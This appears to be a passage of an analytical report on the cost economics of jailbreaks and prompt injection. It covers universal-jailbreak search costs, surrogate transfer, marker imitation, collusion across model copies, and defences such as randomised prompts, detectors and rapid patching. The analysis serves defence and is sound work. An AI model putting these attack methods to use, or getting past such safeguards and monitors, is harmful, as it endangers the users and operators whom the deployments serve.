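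At least one proposed rating scheme separates these quantities. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system that gives jailbreaks for cyber attacks four scores, each from zero to three. The score for ease of discovery corresponds to F, and the score for ease of use to v. The score for added capability is close to b, because it is zero if the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. The fourth score measures the range of tasks the jailbreak works for. None of the scores measures how many deployments an attacker could reach, so two jailbreaks with the same rating could do very different amounts of harm. The Forum advises against relying on the draft for now and is taking comments until 21 December.

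### What FAR.AI paid to find a universal jailbreak

The $278 comes from FAR.AI's test of random combinations of jailbreak techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, took the techniques mostly from papers, code repositories and forums. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways. One experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) composed the expert-guided combinations.

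The researchers tested the combinations in June and July 2026 on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so they tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to this full set.

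The random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and found 63 universal jailbreaks, an average of about $58 each. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost about $5,000 and found 18, an average of about $278 each.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what that attacker would spend in each domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
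|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

These estimates are higher than the averages, partly because they allow for near-duplicates among the jailbreaks. In its launch statement, FAR.AI gave $24 for cyber attacks on Grok, compared with $206 in the table. It also claimed that $58 was enough to find an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. That seems overstated, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

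### How the cost estimate works

The estimate is for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time. They test each one on eight requests and drop it if fewer than half succeed. They test each survivor on more requests, up to 103 in total, and stop once they accept one as universal. With 103 requests, they have an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is 85%, and a 5% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 75%.

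Let m be the average price of a test message, h the average chance that a combination passes the eight-request screen, and w_j the chance that combination j passes both stages. For n combinations, the estimated search cost is

$$F = m\,\big[\,8 + 95h\,\big] \cdot \frac{n}{\sum_{j} w_j} \cdot d$$

The bracket is the average number of messages the attacker uses on each combination. The fraction is the average number of combinations the attacker tries before one passes. The factor d is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and larger if many are variations on one idea, because ten versions of the same trick give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different tricks.

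Suppose a message costs five cents, a tenth of combinations pass the screen, and one in 50 passes both stages. The attacker sends an average of 17.5 messages per combination, or 875 in all, and pays about $44. If d is 2, the cost is about $88.

Without screening, the cost estimates for Gemini rise to between $1,900 and $6,200, depending on the domain. The median estimate for Gemini varies from $285 to $979 as the screen goes from three requests to 30. With the illustrative values for v, s and b, these medians put the break-even point between 983 and about 3,400 deployments. The ranking of the models stays the same throughout, so the estimates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

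The formula gives no finite answer for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, on which no combination proved universal, so Timm and colleagues calculate a lower bound. If a share q of all combinations worked, the chance that n random ones would all fail is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}$$

If a fraction q of combinations work, the chance that n random tries all fail is about 5% when nq is 3. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 combinations work. An attacker drawing at random would then need more than 333 tries on average to find one that does. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a minimum cost of $14,200.

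However, $14,200 is a minimum for the average search, and some attackers will succeed for less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent $1,000 would still have about a 7% chance of success. The same figure also appears for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even when the attacker skips the screen. The formula should give different values, since the models' prices differ and skipping the screen increases the number of messages. The figure therefore looks like a common cap and probably isn't a measurement of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in particular.

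The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. Timm and colleagues used *static* attacks, which send fixed text and don't adapt to the model's replies. They left out adaptive methods as too expensive to run at this scale, but say they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker shows safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure, so persistence seems to help attackers there too.

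The dollar figures include only the model provider's charges for messages. An attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit would also have to build one. An expert would need far fewer messages, because the red-teamer's combinations were universal much more often than random ones, but the expert's time costs money. However, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so universal jailbreaks may be more common, and cheaper to find, than the estimates suggest.

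Prices can also change unevenly across domains from one version of a model to the next. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain they found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear. iAfrica has already reported tracker results for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the $58 and $278 prices are for older models.

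### What a success is worth

Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. This matters because a jailbreak can make a model less competent, for instance by forcing it to answer in a cipher. If that loss of competence were large, b would be small and many attacks wouldn't be worth carrying out.

Jailbreaking no longer seems to reduce strong models' capabilities by much. In an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. If the attacker's gain fell in the same proportion, the break-even point in the $278 example would rise from 959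 deployments to 1,458 for Haiku and 1,042 for Opus.

Multiple-choice tests may understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance on longer work. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable.

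### Measuring the search in computation

Dollar figures depend on what a provider charges. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, in trillions (TFLOPs). They tested three kinds of attack on small open models with up to eight billion parameters. A template attack inserts the harmful request into one of eight stock prompts that disguise it. A rewriting attack uses another language model to revise the request after each failure. A gradient attack uses the target's weights to search for a suffix to add to the request, as Zou and colleagues did.

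Each attack had up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. The main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time the attack had succeeded on half of them:

| Target model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
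| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Most of these differences would not be visible from success rates alone. Against the larger Qwen2.5 model, the rewriting and template attacks both succeeded on about 95% of requests within ten attempts, but the rewriting attack needed 70% more computation to succeed on half of them. The gradient attack needed more than 17 times as much computation as the template attack and succeeded less often. An attacker will use the attack that works with the least computation, so the model's work factor is closer to the template attack's 22.8 than to the gradient attack's 399.7.

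Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that making a model larger protects it well against gradient attacks but hardly at all against templates. However, much of the twentyfold rise in the gradient column comes from counting operations, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and so needs about 15 times as many operations for each step of the search. The attack did get harder, since its success rate within ten attempts fell from 99% to 73%, but by much less than a factor of 20.

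The extra safety training on Qwen3 made template attacks slightly harder and gradient attacks much easier. Within ten attempts, the gradient attack succeeded on 36% of requests before the training and 67% after it. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered only natural-language prompts, which the gradient attack's suffixes don't resemble. Safety training can therefore make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another, which an average across attacks would hide.

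All of these attacks take little computing time in practice. A gradient run on 200 requests took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. The experiments started a new search for every request, so these times are for attacks tailored to a single request. If one suffix works on many requests or deployments, the computing time per use falls each time it is reused.

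### Searching on a cheaper model

An attacker can also lower F by searching on a small model and sending the result to a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues built suffixes on a *surrogate*, an open model that stands in for the target, and then used them on Qwen3-8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests in one collection and 6% in another. More searching on the surrogate soon stopped raising the success rate, so it never came close to 50%.

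The paper identifies its surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO (eight billion parameters) in the description of the method, but as Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) in the results, tables and figures. The smaller model is almost certainly right. The paper reports an efficiency of 0.0049 successes per TFLOP and a success rate of at most 15%, which together imply a search of at most about 31 TFLOPs. That fits the small Qwen model, on which reaching the halfway mark took 20 TFLOPs, but not Tulu3-8B-DPO, on which it took 521. Ehghaghi and colleagues say that this kind of transfer takes a fraction of the compute of a direct attack, which is plausible, but they report no direct gradient attack on Qwen3-8B that would show how much it saves.

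A cheap search can be worthwhile even if the attack it finds is worse. Suppose a surrogate cuts F from $278 to $13.90 and s from 30% to 15%, with v and b as before. The attack now pays from 100 deployments instead of 959. An attacker with many targets would still prefer the expensive one. In general, if attack 1 costs more to find than attack 2 but works more often, attack 1 earns more once

$$N > \frac{F_1 - F_2}{(s_1 - s_2)\,b}$$

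In this example, that happens at 1,761 deployments or more. The more deployments share a weakness, the more an attacker can afford to spend on a reliable attack, so developers shouldn't assume that criminals will stop at the cheapest attack that works.

### Hours of expert work

Testers sometimes measure a search by how long it takes a skilled person. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that for some models, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, though testers still broke every system. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so F doesn't rise automatically as models improve, and developers have to work to raise it.

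At an illustrative $100 an hour, ten minutes of expert work costs about $17 and seven hours costs $700. With v, s and b as before, the break-even point rises from 58 deployments to 2,414. That increase might protect the email company's 1,000 customers from an attacker who wants money, but it would do little for a product with a million users.

Much more effort has gone into testing Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for harmful requests and answers. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on them mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming". At $100 an hour, every thousand hours would cost $100,000, and an attacker would need about 345,000 deployments to recover that. But the total hours in a test aren't the same as F, because they include the time of people who would never have succeeded, and skilled attackers may be much faster than the average tester. Researchers have also automated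 part of the search for ways past such classifiers, replacing expert hours with cheaper machine time.

### Defences that cost something on every query

An attacker pays F once, but many defences add to the defender's costs every time the model runs. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, because they have more opportunity to detect an attack. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, switching on reasoning roughly halved the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast. The model must do this extra reasoning on ordinary queries too, because hostile queries aren't identified in advance.

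Suppose the email company's 1,000 assistants each process 50 emails a day, and extra reasoning adds a tenth of a cent per email. The defence then costs $50 a day, or $18,250 a year. That is far more than the $278 an attacker may have spent, but the company should compare it with the harm the defence prevents. If each hijacked inbox costs its owner $500, and extra reasoning cuts s from 30% to 3%, a single attack on every customer does $15,000 of damage instead of $150,000. The defence is worth its cost if such attacks happen more than about once every seven years.

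Cutting s also raises the break-even point more than increasing F by the same factor. Multiplying F by ten raises it from 959 deployments to 9,587, while dividing s by ten raises it to 13,900. Once s falls to 1%, sb is no larger than v and the attack doesn't pay at any scale. Raising the delivery cost v to 30 cents would also make the attack unprofitable at any scale.

But if every deployment reasons for longer, so does the attacker's own subscription, and they can keep searching on it until they find an email that works anyway. With that email, s may return to 30%. The company would then be paying $50 a day for a defence that only increased the attacker's one-time search cost. To check for this, a tester would have to search against the defended model and then measure how often the best email works on other deployments. The company could also spend less by using extra reasoning only when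 an assistant is about to send a message or take some other risky action.

### When a high search cost still deters

A high search cost protects best when the attacker can't spread it over many deployments. Few deployments may share the weakness, or the developer may fix it after a few uses, so that the attacker has to pay F again. In the example, an attack that reaches only 100 deployments before it stops working is unprofitable if F is above $29.

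The upfront cost F also deters people who can't pay in advance. A bored teenager probably won't spend $14,200 on a search that might find nothing, but a criminal group might. An attacker who wants to cause mass harm has no dollar value for b, so the break-even formula doesn't apply, and F matters only if it exceeds their budget or available time.

Sharing jailbreaks weakens this cost barrier. If a jailbreak costs $278 to find on average, a forum user who spends $28 has only about a 10% chance of finding one. But if a hundred users each spend $28 on independent random searches, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Once that user posts the jailbreak, everyone else can use it without paying for a search.

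Someone who wants dangerous help can use whichever model provides it at the lowest attack cost. FAR.AI expects an attacker to try several other models if one refuses. Raising the search cost for Fable 5 from $14,200 to $100,000 would not stop someone who can get equally useful instructions from Grok for $102. The increase would matter only for help that easier models can't give. An attacker who wants to reach the email company's customers has less choice because the attack must work on the model those customers use, but the attacker can still target a different company's customers.

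A long search is also easier to catch when the attacker runs it through the developer's service. If each test message has a 1% chance of getting the account banned and a new account costs $20, bans add an expected 20 cents per message, or $175 for an 875-message search. FAR.AI's estimates don't include this cost. An attacker who searches using a surrogate model on their own computer avoids the risk of a ban until they send the finished attack.

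## Defences that make reuse fail

A developer can make reuse fail without making any single deployment harder to break. One way is to make the deployments differ, so that an attack found on one rarely works on the others. Another is to notice an attack as it spreads and block it on every deployment.

### A different copy for every buyer

Zhang and colleagues designed *parameter rewriting* to stop a buyer who practises on their own car and then alters a road sign for everyone else. The seller trains one image classifier and gives each buyer a copy with a small secret alteration, which takes no further training. Their best method works as follows:

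1. The seller picks a secret random seed for the buyer. The seed determines a set of random patterns for each category, such as "stop sign".
2. When the copy receives a picture, it measures how closely the picture matches each pattern, which gives one number per pattern.
3. The copy measures how far each number is from the nearest point on a regular grid. A category gets a higher extra score when its numbers are close to grid points.
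4. The copy adds the extra scores to the original classifier's scores and answers with the category that has the highest total.

If M(x) is the original classifier's list of scores for picture x, and R_i(x) is the list of extra scores for buyer i, the copy's scores are

$$M_i(x) = \frac{M(x) + R_i(x)}{\|M(x) + R_i(x)\|_1}$$

where the denominator rescales them to add up to 1.

On an ordinary picture, one category usually scores so far above the others that the extra scores don't change the answer. Accuracy on German traffic signs fell only from 95.8% to 95.3%. But the extra scores rise and fall very steeply as the picture changes, and an attacker's search tends to follow the steepest route to a wrong answer. The search therefore mostly exploits the extra scores in the attacker's own copy, which differ from those in the victim's copy.

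The table gives the share of successful attacks on one copy that also worked on another. The HopSkipJump and GeoDA attacks both use only the classifier's final answer.

| How the copies differ | Traffic signs, HopSkipJump | Traffic signs, GeoDA | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training from scratch | 7.0% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 27.0% |
| Parameter rewriting | 0.5% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
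| Both | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The paper's abstract compares the 0.5% with 6.5% for separately trained copies, but its results table gives 7.0%.

HopSkipJump still broke the attacker's own rewritten copy on 96.4% of traffic signs, compared with 99.0% for an unrewritten copy. Rewriting cut successful reuse by a factor of 14, but a tester who attacked one copy at a time would have concluded that it did almost nothing.

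However, attackers choose their own search method, and when that method was GeoDA, rewriting did slightly worse on traffic signs than separate training. The seller should therefore plan for a success rate of 8.4% rather than 0.5%. In the earlier example, an attack needed 959 deployments to break even. A success rate of 0.5% would make that attack unprofitable at any scale, but 8.4% would only raise the break-even point to 3,757 deployments.

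Rewriting's main advantage is that it uses few computing resources. Training copies separately took about 3,800 seconds per copy on one graphics processor, or 44 days for 1,000 copies. Rewriting adds 2 kilobytes of storage per copy and 0.4 milliseconds to an answer that takes 3.5 milliseconds. Earlier methods trained models together to make them fail differently, but one had produced only two models and another only six. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a seller could trace an altered picture to the copy that produced it, since each copy leaves its own imprint. That might deter a buyer who gave their real name.

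### Attackers who combine several copies

An attacker can respond by buying several copies, which Zhang and colleagues call a *collusion attack*. They tested an attacker who averages the copies' scores, searches for a picture that fools the average, and keeps it only if it also fools each copy. They assumed this attacker had worked out every copy's weights. The success rate against the victim rose steadily with the number of copies.

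Averaging helps the attacker because the secret alterations differ between copies and partly cancel out, while every copy contains the same original classifier. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) measured which part of a copy was responsible when an attack succeeded. In most cases, either the extra scores or the original classifier caused nearly all of the change. The extra scores had less influence when the attacker used eight copies instead of one. An attack that exploits a weakness in the original classifier will probably work on every buyer's copy.

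Zhang, Fang and Chang solved this by varying how much weight a copy gives its extra scores. The weight is high when the original classifier's top two categories are nearly tied, because an attack is most likely to exploit the original's own weakness there. It is also high when one category is far ahead, because large extra scores then leave the answer unchanged. It is low in between. The weight also changes as the attacker alters the picture, so the attacker is searching against a copy whose scoring keeps changing.

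On CIFAR-10, the collusion attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. With fixed weights, it kept rising, and the researchers expect it to eventually reach 100%. If the 15% success rate held across 1,000 cars, one altered sign would fool about 150 of them.

The 15% comes from a single attack, designed by the same people who designed the defence. They tried a second attack, which could handle at most ten copies, and couldn't tell whether its success rate was levelling off or still rising slowly. They also report that varying the weight reduced HopSkipJump's success on the attacker's own copy from 96.4% to 40.2% for traffic signs. But their tests limited how much the attack could change each input, and the 96.4% is the same as the figure in the earlier paper, which mentions no such limit. Part of the drop may therefore come from the limit.

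A company that relies on differences between deployments also needs to make it hard for one person to open many accounts. An attacker might get forty trial accounts with an email service for almost nothing, whereas forty cars would be a serious expense for most attackers.

### Secret and random prompts for language models

These results are all for classifiers of very small pictures. Zhang and colleagues think a simpler form of rewriting would also work on text. It adds the classifier's own scores a second time, in a secret order that differs between copies. The email company could try this on a filter that sorts emails into hostile and harmless, but two categories have only two possible orders, so it would get only two different filters unless it added dummy categories.

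Varying a language model's prompt is easier than varying its weights. An agent's software often puts markers around text from outside and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can imitate the closing one and write new instructions after it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a defence that chooses the markers at random for each request, which takes only 0.06 milliseconds. The 1,200 attacks tested, based on 12 published methods, succeeded 1.92% of the time against GPT-4 and 8.17% against Llama 3.

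For an attacker who knows the whole list of n pairs of markers and guesses one, they calculate the success rate as

$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{p}$$

where p̄ is the average success rate after a wrong guess. With 100 pairs and a p̄ of 5%, P is 5.95%. If an attacker sent such an email to 1,000 deployments, it would break about 60 of them: ten where the guess was right and 50 where it didn't matter.

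Adding more markers reduces only the first term. The second term is an average over attacks, and an attacker who reuses one email will choose an email that works whatever the markers are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each, most of them more than 90% of the time. One of their successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's own task. This injection doesn't depend on imitating a marker, so random markers probably wouldn't stop it.

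It also matters whether a defence randomises per request or per deployment. If every deployment draws new markers for each request, all deployments behave alike on average, so an attacker can send the same email to their own mailbox 50 times and learn roughly how often it will work on everyone else's. If each deployment instead has its own permanent secret, success on the attacker's mailbox may depend on a secret that no other customer has, which makes it a worse guide to success elsewhere. But an attacker who learns one customer's secret can keep using it against that customer.

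Such a secret also has to stay hidden, although the model reads it with every request. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes three kinds of protection: instructions never to reveal the prompt, checks for leaked text in the model's replies, and replacing the prompt with an optimized representation that people can't read. Even a secret that can leak gives some protection against reuse, because an attacker who must first extract it from each victim has to attack each one separately.

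*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes a detector in which a second model has to repeat a secret key while reading a suspicious text. If the key is missing from its reply, an injection has probably distracted it. Each deployment could have its own key, but this would not catch an email that hijacks the assistant and still lets the second model repeat any key it is given.

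Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, use an evolutionary search to find a rule for inserting punctuation into prompts, which disrupts many jailbreaks. They tested one rule on 33 open models with 22 types of attack. The most common severity score fell from 10, which means full compliance, to 2, while the average score on harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. They tested fixed attacks and claim no protection against someone who knows the rule. If all 33 models share the rule, an attacker who finds a prompt that survives it could reuse that prompt on many of them. An operator could evolve a separate rule for each deployment, but this would help only if prompts that survive one rule usually fail under another.

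Brodt and colleagues also list a jailbreak defence that the security firm Sophos presented in 2025 as "getting salty with LLMs". The name apparently refers to salts, the random values that protect stored passwords.

A tester could check whether any of these schemes prevents reuse by copying Zhang and colleagues' method. The tester would give 100 deployments different secrets, search for attacks on one with full knowledge of the scheme, and replay the successful attacks on the other 99. Much of the existing evidence is weaker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most evaluations use a fixed set of attacks. It recommends enforcing security limits in the application's code instead of relying on the model. For example, if the email company's software never sends mail to a new address without the owner's approval, a hostile email can't bypass that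 rule by manipulating the model, however many customers receive it.

### Catching an attack while it spreads

Each time an attacker reuses an attack, someone has another chance to notice it. Suppose that victims or monitoring systems notice each use with probability q, independently of the others. The first use they notice is then number 1/q on average. If the attack continues at r uses a day and a patch takes d days, the expected total is

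$$\mathbb{E}[\text{uses}] \approx \frac{1}{q} + rd$$

With q at 1% and 500 uses a day, an attacker gets about 1,100 uses if the patch takes two days and about 600 if it takes one. In the $278 example, the attacker needs 959 uses to break even, so on average they would make a profit of about $41 if the patch took two days and lose about $104 if it took one.

The formula assumes a steady rate of use, but the attacker can send the email to all 1,000 customers within a minute. A patch then protects only the customers whose assistants haven't read the email yet. Here r is the rate at which the assistants read their mail, and it could be high enough to make even a one-day patch useless. A short delay before an assistant acts on mail from a new sender would reduce r.

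Even an instant patch doesn't make quiet attacks unprofitable. If q, the chance that each use is noticed, falls to 0.1%, the attacker gets 1,000 uses on average before anyone notices, which is enough to profit. An injection that copies private mail and leaves no trace in the assistant's summary could easily have a lower q than one that deletes files.

The chances may also not be independent. When 1,000 customers receive the same email, a filter that misses the first will usually miss the other 999 too. If a filter always recognizes 1% of attack emails and never recognizes the rest, q averages 1%, but 99% of attacks will spread without any warning from the filter. The company therefore needs other sources of warning, such as customer reports of odd behaviour or records of unusual outgoing mail.

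The table gives the expected number of uses for several response times at 500 uses a day. The antivirus company Cylance had a patch three days after learning of the bypass.

| Response time | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 600 | 1,500 |
| 3 days | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 7 days | 3,600 | 4,500 |
| 90 days | 45,100 | 46,000 |

Retraining the main model is probably near the bottom of the table. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) say in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. They argue for a separate, smaller detector that a developer can update much more often.

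### Filters that learn from recent attacks

A patch that blocks only the exact text of an attack is easy to avoid by rewording the attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter can generalize from a few examples. They used six kinds of jailbreak, including coded messages, harmful requests nested in tasks such as completing a table, and gradual persuasion over several turns. Given one successful example of each kind, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of it with different harmful requests. The researchers then trained a filter on the imitations and on harmless prompts.

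The filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the kinds it had seen by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three models. Against altered versions, such as attacks that used Morse code in place of the original ciphers, the reduction was still more than 15-fold. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the altered ones.

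If a 15-fold reduction applied to the $278 attack, its success rate would fall from 30% to 2%, and the break-even point would rise from 959 deployments to 27,800. A 240-fold reduction would make the attack unprofitable at any scale. But the researchers had prepared the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep rewording the attack until a version got past the new filter. That version would then work on every deployment using the filter. Peng and colleagues mention one earlier defence that people publicly broke within hours of its release. They also assume that the developer can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is the hardest part when an attack is quiet.

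*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence meant to respond to new attacks almost immediately. After each reply, a language model judges whether an attack succeeded. If so, it writes and stores a rule about the attack's structure, such as refusing requests hidden behind several layers of role-play, without any model being retrained. Later prompts with the same structure trigger the rule, even if the request itself is different. Hu and Hooi report that the method substantially reduced jailbreaks and withstood an adaptive attack that combined several structures to avoid triggering the rules.

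With this method, detection matters far more than patching speed. If the judge misses a successful attack, it writes no rule and the attack keeps working. The judge runs on the same model as the assistant that was attacked, so it may well miss the same attacks. A company would also have to share the rules between its deployments. If each of the email company's assistants kept its own rules, an attack could succeed once against every customer before a rule blocked it.

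### How long public jailbreaks last

Piet and colleagues built a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on prompts. Over those months, newer prompts kept replacing the popular ones.

Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that old examples remained useful. A detector trained only on the first month's data still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. Over the whole period, it missed about 4% of jailbreaks. A detector retrained every week, with its own predictions as labels, missed only 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with human labels. In the last month, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining.

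These results suggest that the style of public jailbreaks lasted for many months. They don't show how long any one prompt kept working, because votes measure popularity and people can keep voting for a prompt after it stops working. The researchers also used the votes to simulate how often people sent each JailbreakChat prompt, so most of the jailbreaks in the dataset are not a record of real use. A new model can stop an attack from working much more abruptly than filters do, as happened to the "Fake Chain-of-Thought" method between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

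Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about their detector. The detector did badly on unfamiliar kinds of attack, catching only 14% of successful jailbreaks that used suffixes from Zou and colleagues' method. They therefore added a monitor that tests whether a jailbreak can be reused. When a reply looks harmful, the monitor separates the jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught 79% of the successful suffix attacks.

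The more requests a jailbreak works on, the easier it is for this monitor to detect. But the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the email company's 50,000 emails a day would produce 500 false alarms, compared with 50 at 0.1%. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert human analysts, who could then add new examples to the main detector's training data.

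### One patch for every hosted deployment

When a company hosts all of its deployments, it can install a new filter for every customer at once. This advantage of sharing one model partly offsets the risk that one attack breaks every deployment. If the email company split its customers between two models, it would have to check every patch on both.

Customers who run their own copies may install the patch late or never. Cylance sent its update automatically, yet Skylight Cyber found two months later that the bypass still worked on the home edition. If 5% of a million self-hosted copies never received a patch, an attacker would still have 50,000 targets, worth $14,500 at the earlier figure of 29 cents of profit per delivery. A published patch can also help attackers by showing them what to look for in old copies.

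Combining different deployments with a shared filter works better than either alone, because every failed delivery is a chance to notice the attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being noticed, an attacker makes 100 attempts on average before anyone notices. With identical deployments and a 30% success rate, about 30 of those attempts succeed. If secret differences between deployments cut the success rate to 0.5%, an average of only 0.5 succeed, assuming that failures are as noticeable as successes. Every customer would still have the same filter, so the company would have to test whether one email could get past it and also work despite the differences between deployments.
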